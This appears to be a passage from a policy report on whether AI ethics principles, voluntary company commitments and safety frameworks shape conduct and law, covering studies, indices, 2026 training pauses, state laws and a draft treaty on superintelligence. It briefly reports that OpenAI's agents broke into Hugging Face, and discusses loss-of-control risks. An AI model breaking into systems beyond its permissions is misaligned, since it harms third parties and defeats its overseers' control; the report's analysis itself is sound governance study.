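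Conflicts between principles also remain. If an AI system helps a security service identify a suspect, officials may not want to tell the suspect that there is anything to appeal. A right of appeal in security cases is of little use unless someone decides when secrecy can override it.

Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, accepted that much of the work is still to come. He said in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement that "it is on us to turn these principles into responsible practice". To him, this means deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being able to intervene when something goes wrong. These are sensible engineering tasks, but they require turning principles into practice, and Mittelstadt found no proven method for doing that in AI development.

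An appeal also comes after a decision, and usually concerns one person. It suits a wrong grade or a refused medical treatment, which can often be corrected, but not releasing a model's weights or starting a self-improvement loop, which may be impossible to reverse. A comparable safeguard for frontier research would have to work beforehand, for example by giving a named person the power to stop a training run and protecting that person from dismissal. The implications Thesis9 describes concern appeals, manipulation and data centres, and the managers in the example could follow all of them and still choose Plan A.

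## Do companies and governments keep to what they have endorsed?

Broad principles are hard to test, so most evidence on compliance concerns texts more specific than the Dumfries House headlines. Researchers have tested whether a professional code changes what software developers say they would do, and have scored companies against promises they made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Far less research covers governments.

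### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and says the code is meant as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it works that way with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals.

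The participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which the software in some cars cut emissions only when it detected an inspection.

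The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it seems. With about 50 professionals in each group, a difference on a single dilemma had to be nearly 20 percentage points before it was unlikely to be due to chance, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also just heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. And participants only said what they intended to do. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two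 that found no significant effect.

Nineteen students mentioned afterwards that they recognised the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This is only a correlation, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But it suggests that a vivid example of what went wrong may influence developers more than a list of principles does.

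The ACM code covers computing in general and is written for individuals. A few executives decide whether to train a more capable model, and they have much more at stake than a volunteer filling in a questionnaire. Studies of what companies have done are therefore more relevant to superintelligence.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights and support the use of AI on society's greatest challenges. Of the eight commitments, the last of these comes closest to benefit sharing.

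*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The researchers looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria, Anthropic 24 and Apple four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with the safety of the most capable models, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

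A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security may not want to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything. High scores can be misleading too. Companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images if they made no audio or image models.

Some promises were much easier to score than others. It is fairly simple to check whether a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. But the companies also promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to protect children, and the researchers had to decide what would count. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some sexual exploitation. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their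 480 decisions, and Wang and colleagues say ambiguous wording was a main cause of the disagreements.

Even these promises are specific compared with a call for prudence, for which a researcher would have to invent the whole test.

The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company can keep a promise by continuing to do what it already did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had to tell customers that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

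The White House said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it set up no mechanism to monitor what they did or report it to the public.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. A framework is a policy that describes how a company will identify severe risks and what it will do about them. Breaking this promise is easier to establish than breaking a principle, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The Chinese company Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, had still not published one in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so it is reasonable to say that it broke its promise.

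The quality of a framework is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published by then against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%.

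These percentages describe what the companies promised, not whether they did it. They may also be low partly because nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. Most companies could therefore have promised much more without inventing anything.

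Vague wording was again part of the problem. Companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause in development, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors' models already make possible. If one company releases a model that gives some help to people who want to make a biological weapon, a second could argue that its equally dangerous model adds no risk, and a third could say the same of a slightly more dangerous one. Each company would have followed its framework while the danger grew.

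Governments did not follow up either. The Paris statement contained no thresholds for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had meant to propose some by then. Priorities had changed, but no rule was broken. No study in this group scores governments as researchers have scored companies. Governments promised less and would probably be harder to score.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly index is a broader assessment. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before 4 June. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas. "Existential safety" covers what a company is doing to prevent its most advanced systems from causing a catastrophe.

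| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades measure how adequate the expert reviewers consider each company's practices, so a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still fail. The reviewers weight the evidence as they see fit, and the Future of Life Institute publishes only their averages, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

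The institute wants superintelligence prohibited, so it isn't a neutral publisher. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, signed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, and another, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which helped organise "Pacing the Frontier". Experts who thought superintelligence was distant would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, though they might have ranked the companies in the same order.

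Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, and they took the bottom four places. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, but not answering also gives the reviewers less to reward. Mistral, which came last, complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add the controls they need. That is a fair point about product filters, but it doesn't explain why Mistral, which also made the Seoul promise, should not publish a full safety framework.

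### Why adopting a norm may not pay

Companies may ignore a norm even if they all want everyone to follow it. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) modelled this problem mathematically in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*. The players are AI researchers, who belong to groups such as laboratories. Each player either cooperates, by following a proposed norm, or defects, by ignoring it.

Every player starts with the same wealth, and cooperating costs a fraction *c* of it. If enough members of a group cooperate, the norm succeeds and nobody loses anything more. If too few do, there is a probability *r* that every member loses a fraction *m* of their starting wealth. Defectors never pay the cost of cooperating, so they always do better than cooperators in the same group.

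In a hypothetical group of five players, each has 100 points and gives up 10 by cooperating. If fewer than three cooperate, each player has a 50% chance of losing everything. A player's average result depends on what the other four do.

| Others who cooperate | Points if the player cooperates | Points if the player defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 |
| 3 or 4 | 90 | 100 |

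A player gains from cooperating only when exactly two others cooperate, because the player's decision then determines whether the norm succeeds. With any other number, the sacrifice doesn't change the outcome. In general, a player gains on average from cooperating if the probability that their decision determines the outcome, multiplied by *r* and *m*, is greater than *c*.

Players in the model imitate each other rather than work this out. The simulation repeatedly picks two players at random, and one may copy the other's strategy. Copying is more likely the better the other's strategy has scored. At the settings LaCroix and Mohseni used, a player whose strategy scores 10 points less than the other's switches about 62% of the time. Some players also change strategy at random.

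In the five-player example, cooperation tends to spread if between about 24% and 76% of the population already cooperates. Below 24%, a player rarely finds exactly two cooperators among the other four, so defectors do better and cooperation collapses. Above 76%, so many people cooperate that some can stop without consequences. The population can therefore settle either at almost no cooperation or with about three quarters cooperating.

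Group size matters a great deal. Suppose that the groups have 20 members instead of five, 12 of whom must cooperate, and everything else stays the same. A single player then has at most an 18% chance of deciding whether enough members cooperate. Avoiding an expected loss of 50 points is therefore worth at most about nine points, less than the 10 the player gives up by cooperating. Cooperating therefore never leaves the player better off, however many people have already adopted the norm.

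LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that norms are most likely to succeed when they require little sacrifice, apply to small groups and address a danger people take seriously. They also recommend voluntary participation, so that willing people can find each other, and advise against combining many proposals in one text, because someone who objects to one part may reject the whole. UNESCO was drafting its Recommendation at the time, and they saw little reason to expect it to be much more effective than the 84 earlier documents.

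Because the model assumes that players who say they will cooperate do so, it can help to explain why a company endorses a norm, but not whether the company then keeps to it. It also leaves out fines, rewards and damage to a company's reputation, all of which could change the payoffs. LaCroix and Mohseni present their results as tentative hypotheses that need testing against evidence.

The advice about small groups is particularly doubtful for superintelligence. In the model, a group that cooperates successfully is safe whatever other groups do. But if five careful laboratories agreed not to build an uncontrollable system and a sixth built one, the five would suffer along with everyone else. The group would therefore have to include everyone able to build such a system, even the reckless ones, though it may still be small.

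One careless developer might also be enough to cause a disaster. If all five players in the example must cooperate, a player gains from cooperating only if each of the others is at least 67% likely to do so. But nobody can free-ride, because any defection makes the norm fail. Companies in this position would mainly need good reason to trust each other.

### Pledges that companies rewrote

Companies more often change a promise than announce that they will break it. OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits, and its newer principles do not mention the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both restrictions in February 2025. The change was easy to notice because the restrictions were specific. The promise to be "socially beneficial"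 is so vague that Google could have continued to make it regardless of what it sold to armies.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still limits the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In the changes most relevant to superintelligence, the same four companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems came close to certain danger levels, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse this change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it intends to have at each level of capability. Russell said the companies in general now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to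 do so".

Russell's wording is harsher than the published findings require, and there is a serious argument for the change. A careful company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a careless one, which could leave everyone less safe. In the five-player example, too, a lone cooperator gets 40 points instead of 50 and prevents nothing. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals did was perhaps always unrealistic.

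But the companies knew they had competitors when they made these pledges. A promise gives outsiders very little protection if the company withdraws it as its systems approach the danger level, which is when outsiders would need it. Stelling and colleagues add that companies often do not publish a list of their changes and the reasons for them, so it is difficult to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

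### The pauses of 2026

Some companies did slow down in the second half of 2026. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July (Kahn, 2026). Axios reported that Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the pause. By September, Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

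Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research.

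Days later, the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its forecasters' median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. A delay at one company would have so little effect because its researchers can keep looking for better methods and its rivals can keep training.

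The estimate comes from a model and could be wrong by a lot. It also measures only one possible benefit of a delay. If Anthropic spent six weeks making its systems harder to steal and easier to supervise, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise. The figure is a stronger reason not to rely on one company to slow the whole industry than it is a reason to reject the delay.

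### Can any statement take the credit?

Crediting a principles statement with any of this restraint would require showing that the decision-makers knew of the statement and would probably have acted differently without it. This is hard to show for any of the main texts.

The Dumfries House Principles appeared four days after Amodei's announcement. People from Anthropic had taken part in the talks since September, so the talks could have had some influence on the announcement, but nobody has said that they did. Amodei did not sign the Statement on Superintelligence. A six-week delay fits the call for strict safety measures in Asilomar principle 22, but almost any precaution would fit it too.

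The best candidate is "Pacing the Frontier". When Anthropic explained its earlier changes of pace, it noted that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed the letter, and said it would soon explain how it planned to contribute to that effort, Fortune reported. The title Amodei chose in November also echoes the letter. But Amodei both signed the letter and decided on the delay, so his signature and the delay may both reflect what he already believed. It is plausible that the signatures of hundreds of colleagues made the delay easier to defend inside Anthropic, though nobody outside the company can check this.

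An even more obvious explanation for OpenAI's pause is that the company had just watched its own agents attack another company. Like the students who remembered Dieselgate, its executives had a concrete example of what could go wrong. OpenAI had also pledged in its safety policy to pause development if a system reached the "critical" level of risk. Nolan reports that several outside experts told Fortune the incident might have crossed that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The pause is a good example of a company keeping a voluntary commitment only if OpenAI stopped because of its policy rather than out of fear.

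The evidence therefore doesn't show that any principles statement caused a particular pause. It doesn't rule out an effect either, because the statements may have influenced what executives and their staff considered responsible long before anyone had to make a decision.

### "You could just stop"

Many critics of "Pacing the Frontier" thought the letter showed that its signatories were doing too little. The signatories asked the US government to help slow AI research, while most of them went on doing that research. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found this to be the most common criticism. It paraphrases Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as mocking people who beg the government to stop the work they are doing. Samira Khan accused the signatories of claiming moral superiority without acting.

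Others doubted the companies' motives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already said he did not think Anthropic's June call for a way to pause was genuine. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that Amodei wants to "keep going full speed ahead". The policy analyst Adam Thierer objected to leading laboratories asking for constraints on the whole sector, and argued that a global body would not restrain China.

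The usual reply is that slowing down alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down, but any one that does so alone risks losing to its rivals. Nolan reports a similar view among experts, who say companies want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone. Vie McCoy, who defended the letter, said it was a request for the government to do something the laboratories could not do by themselves.

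The first of this reply's two claims, that a company would lose too much by slowing down alone, needs qualification. In 2026, OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and Anthropic put off a major training run for at least six, so both could evidently withstand some delay. A year-long pause would be harder for companies that depend on investors' expectations of growth, and roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to AI, according to Axios.

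The other claim is that a company would achieve little by slowing down alone. The AI Futures Project's estimate strongly supports this. If a six-week delay at one leading company gains the world two or three days, the critics are asking for a sacrifice that would barely change when dangerous systems arrive. Slowing down could still prevent an accident at that company, so a company has good reason to stop when its own systems are out of control.

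The criticism also applies more to some signatories than others. An engineer can refuse to work on a project or resign, but can't halt a training run, and the company can usually find a replacement. Amodei, by contrast, could order a delay, and later did. The AI Daily Brief similarly argues that chief scientists and co-founders had the standing to propose a date, draft criteria or a coalition, but proposed none of these in the letter.

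Whether companies need the threat of a penalty to stop racing depends on whether they really face a prisoner's dilemma. In a true one, a company would keep racing even if it knew that all the others would stop, because it would then win, and only a penalty could make it stop. But an executive who believes that a race could end in everyone's death has no reason to want to win it. If that executive could be confident that the others had stopped, stopping would be the best choice, as in the version of the five-player example in which everyone must cooperate. Inspectors might then be enough, without penalties.

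In June, Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. It offered arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model. Such an agreement would have to include Chinese developers, and companies can't negotiate arms control with China.

Instead of stopping alone or waiting for a treaty, a company could promise to extend a delay by a set number of weeks if named rivals did the same and let an outside body check. The company would give up nothing if the rivals refused, and the promise would show whether competition was the real obstacle. Because of antitrust law, a government might at least have to say that it would not prosecute the companies for coordinating.

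When Russell welcomed the Dumfries House Principles, he said that companies cannot go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. In the pauses of 2026, the companies still made the decisions themselves. OpenAI decided when to end its pause, and Anthropic chose how long its delay would last. The pauses also fell short of the "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" that Adler had asked for in September, because neither company's rivals had to do anything.

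## Do the statements lead to binding rules or delay them?

The pauses of 2026 bound only the companies that chose to pause. A law or treaty could make every developer slow down, but writers on soft law disagree about whether statements of principle lead to such rules or delay them.

### Preparation or postponement

One account holds that non-binding statements prepare the way for binding law. Drafters settle what the terms mean, governments find out what they can agree on, and companies get used to testing and reporting. A legislature can then build on much of this work. If this is right, laws would probably reuse the wording of earlier statements, and most of those who endorsed a principle would probably accept a law that enforces it.

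In the other account, soft law delays hard law. A company under pressure can present its principles as proof that it is already acting, and a government can cite voluntary arrangements, or talks about new ones, as a reason to wait. Ben Wagner, who studies technology and human rights, made this argument in a 2018 essay on ethics as an escape from regulation. It is central to the charge of ethics washing, which means using ethical statements to look responsible or to avoid regulation without changing conduct. If this account is right, endorsers will oppose binding versions of their own principles, and governments will cite voluntary measures as a reason to reject bills.

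Wagner set conditions under which ethics would be more than an escape from regulation, including outside participation, independent oversight and an open explanation of how the drafters reached their decisions. The Dumfries House Principles came out of confidential talks, which would not meet the last condition. A year later Daly and colleagues, Wagner among them, argued that ethics works best when it avoids strong claims about right and wrong, because people tend to resist demands from outside. If so, ethics is a poor way to stop a company from doing something profitable.

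The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the EU expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines. His task was to list "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens' behaviour. Industry members objected, and the published text uses the term "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger concluded that companies organise ethical debates to delay binding rules.

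Wörsdörfer (2023), in *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0*, cites Metzinger and complains that the debate relies too much on corporate self-regulation, without monitoring or sanctions. He also warns of "ethics shopping", in which companies move work to countries with laxer rules. But he proposes building legislation partly from the existing guidelines, so he too expects non-binding principles to contribute to binding law.

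The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025, although industry members had kept that red line out of the earlier non-binding guidelines. The weak guidelines did not stop legislators from going further. But the ban took effect almost six years after the guidelines, and the Act does not cover military uses, including autonomous weapons.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The clearest example of a non-binding text entering law is the OECD's definition of an AI system, first set out in its 2019 principles. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, used a similar definition but tied it to a list of programming techniques that other EU institutions thought would date quickly. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and a month later the EU's negotiators agreed on an Act that adopts the revised version almost word for word. Both texts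 describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

This fits the first account well, since the wording is too close to be a coincidence. However, the influence ran in both directions, because the OECD revised its non-binding text partly so that the EU could use it in a law that was already on its way.

The EU's wish to legislate also predated the OECD principles. Daly and colleagues record that in February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to update the legal framework for robotics and to add ethical principles where appropriate. That resolution was not binding either, but it was a request for legislation, unlike a company's published values.

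Ideas about advanced AI also moved partway from non-binding statements into law. The AI Act's preamble refers to "international approaches" that had identified risks such as loss of control and models that copy themselves, which were also concerns at Asilomar and Bletchley. But the preamble only explains the Act. The binding articles require providers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, and set no limit on how capable a model may be.

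The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, used the definition in a treaty. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including three from Council members, and then binds only the countries that have ratified it, not those that have only signed.

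The duties are fairly loose even for those countries. Each can decide whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies directly or to deal with them by other means, and national security is exempt. The convention does not prohibit any use of AI. It requires governments to assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, and a government that decides against a ban after that assessment has still complied.

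### California's resolutions on the Asilomar principles

In 2018, California's legislature adopted ACR 215, a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles. Five years later, a member of the Assembly proposed another, ACR 96. California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) had 52 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors, more than most bills have. In it, the legislature only "expresses its support" for the principles, and the only action it requires is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the author.

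By August 2023 the resolution had passed the Assembly and gone to a Senate committee. A database entry for the State of California lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the two-year session ended that day, so the date is more likely when the resolution lapsed.

The resolutions are non-binding statements about non-binding principles. California's legislature could have used them as an excuse to do nothing more, but it later passed a law on frontier AI. That law owes little to the Asilomar principles, so the resolutions also give little support to the view that non-binding statements lead to binding rules.

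### State laws on frontier AI

In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener proposed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, although all three had promised in Seoul that May to publish safety frameworks. The governor vetoed it in September.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and not punish whistleblowers. The first duty is close to the Seoul promise, so a voluntary commitment became binding in 16 months, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

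Companies' behavior fit both accounts. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked the governor to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have let voluntary arrangements replace state law. That request closely fits what critics describe as ethics washing, though a company also has good reason to want one set of rules instead of several.

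New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws as well. The main sponsors of all three laws wrote the September 2026 letter asking the laboratories for a pacing framework. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) explain that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. In a reversal of the usual order, these legislators passed binding laws first and then turned to a voluntary agreement because the next law would take too long.

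A laboratory that joined such a framework could still cite it as an argument against the next bill. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this, since they did not offer the framework as a substitute for government action.

### From a one-sentence prohibition to a draft treaty

The most detailed attempt to turn a statement on superintelligence into law is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It appeared a month after the Statement on Superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026, and describe it as what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice.

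| Question | Statement on Superintelligence | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What is superintelligence? | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| What is forbidden? | Developing it | Developing it, training above set limits, and some research |
| Who decides? | Not stated | A council that begins with the United States and China, each with a veto |
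| How would anyone detect a violation? | Not stated | Registers of chips, inspections, intelligence services and whistleblowers |
| When does the ban end? | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Left for later decision |

An inspector cannot safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the inspector has to measure computing rather than judge intelligence.

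The limits are in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the draft's threshold for a ban, and requires the largest developers of these models to publish a plan.

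The draft regulates chips to make the limits enforceable. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s, the largest legal private cluster, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, which would slow anyone trying to break the limits with them.

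A fixed limit on computing would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 243 times as many. They therefore want to ban some research on algorithms too, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

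The draft treaty is least definite about when it would end. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agree on methods that work and can control misuse. They do not include public support, which is one of the two conditions in the Statement, so the single sentence that tens of thousands of people signed is more specific on this point than the treaty.

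In its commentary, MIRI calls many of the draft's numbers guesses, and some of the reasoning is already out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could automate AI research. They write that once such systems exist, governments must also control how people run trained models, which would be more invasive. The draft mainly covers training. By October 2026, METR had found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

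The draft also acknowledges that the political will does not exist, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. No government has taken it up. The Sanders–Casar bill in the United States and Alex Sobel's in Britain are national attempts at a similar prohibition, and neither is law. The draft does show how much the Statement's signatories had not yet agreed on. Signing a call for a prohibition did not require them to consider, for example, whether a Chinese inspector should have a veto over an American company's training run.

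### The UN and the Manchester Compact

Governments discussed control of AI at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) recounts the week from a campaigner's point of view in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. On Monday, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared that people must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", but President Trump opposed all global governance of AI. The next day, three company heads addressed the Security Council: Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue. They asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

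None of this was binding. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every country, but the United States can veto them. Aguirre wanted each country to license developers and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market, which a government could do without waiting for the United States.

The same week, Britain announced that it would seek a global agreement on AI during its 2027 G20 presidency. The prime minister presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He promised to work towards common "principles and standards" (B.T., 2026, *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*) and said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

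On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave it four "guardrails", which *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

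*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of Burnham's exchange with the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the heads of House of Commons committees. Burnham called the guardrails "the start of a conversation" and said they drew on talks with the laboratories, some of which had told the government that it needed to intervene. Critics of ethics washing would be wary of principles that drew on such talks, but companies that wanted to avoid state intervention would have been unlikely to ask for it.

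The legal form of the Compact is still open. The Associated Press reports that Burnham wants leaders to ratify it, as countries do with treaties. However, the G20 cannot make law, and its declarations are not binding. Unless the members negotiate a separate treaty, the Manchester meeting will produce another statement of principles. The United States would have to reverse its position to support even that in full.

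Britain has no law on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published 12 days before Burnham spoke, lists ten gaps. The government has no statutory power to see a model before release or to stop a dangerous one, and developers have no general duty to report incidents. The AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it can see models, that dangerous ones will be stopped or that incidents will be reported. The committee wants an international convention and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

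Ministers have been less definite, and there is no timetable for an AI bill. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham later indicated, when asked about a bill, that common international principles should come before further national legislation.

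This closely matches the postponement account, in which a government puts off a law because it hopes for an agreement on principles. But Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and two years later it still had no bill. The Compact cannot have caused that delay, which began earlier, but it gives the government a new reason to continue it.

Burnham's order of priority is defensible because, as the committee itself points out, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. But a British law could set conditions for selling those models in Britain, and it need not get in the way of an international agreement. The EU, for example, passed its AI Act while helping to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention. Burnham also accepted that governments might have to begin some safeguards before the summit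 in November 2027.

### No binding duty to share the benefits

None of the clauses on benefit sharing has become a binding duty. The AI Act and California's SB 53 regulate risk, and neither requires a company to share its income or its technology with people in other countries.

A few measures come close to turning principles of shared benefit into binding rules. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster for researchers, but the legislature would have to fund its construction separately. The OpenAI Foundation must use its assets for charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can enforce this, but the duty comes from charity law and the foundation's own legal documents, not from the promise to humanity in OpenAI's Charter. Ordinary taxes on AI companies are also binding, but governments would collect them even without any principles about shared prosperity.

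MIRI's draft treaty would go somewhat further. Its preamble seeks to preserve access to AI's benefits, but access would again be a reward. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join, and countries outside the agreement could not own large clusters of AI chips. The draft does not guarantee anyone an income.

Burnham's fourth guardrail, that AI should be "built for science and medicine" and kept from bad actors, covers this subject even less. It describes what people should use AI for, but not who should receive the proceeds. A company that used AI to develop a drug that cures a disease could charge any price for it and still fully comply.

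### Would the laws have come anyway?

A law passed after a statement may not have resulted from it. Copied wording is good evidence that the statement shaped the law's contents, but not that it caused the law to be passed. The EU would still have passed an AI Act without the OECD, though probably with a worse definition of AI.

The evidence for delay has the same weakness. Google, Meta and OpenAI would probably have opposed SB 1047 even if they had promised nothing in Seoul, because the bill would have exposed them to new costs and lawsuits. Their opposition is some evidence of how they regard binding rules, but it does not show that the Seoul promise made the veto more likely.

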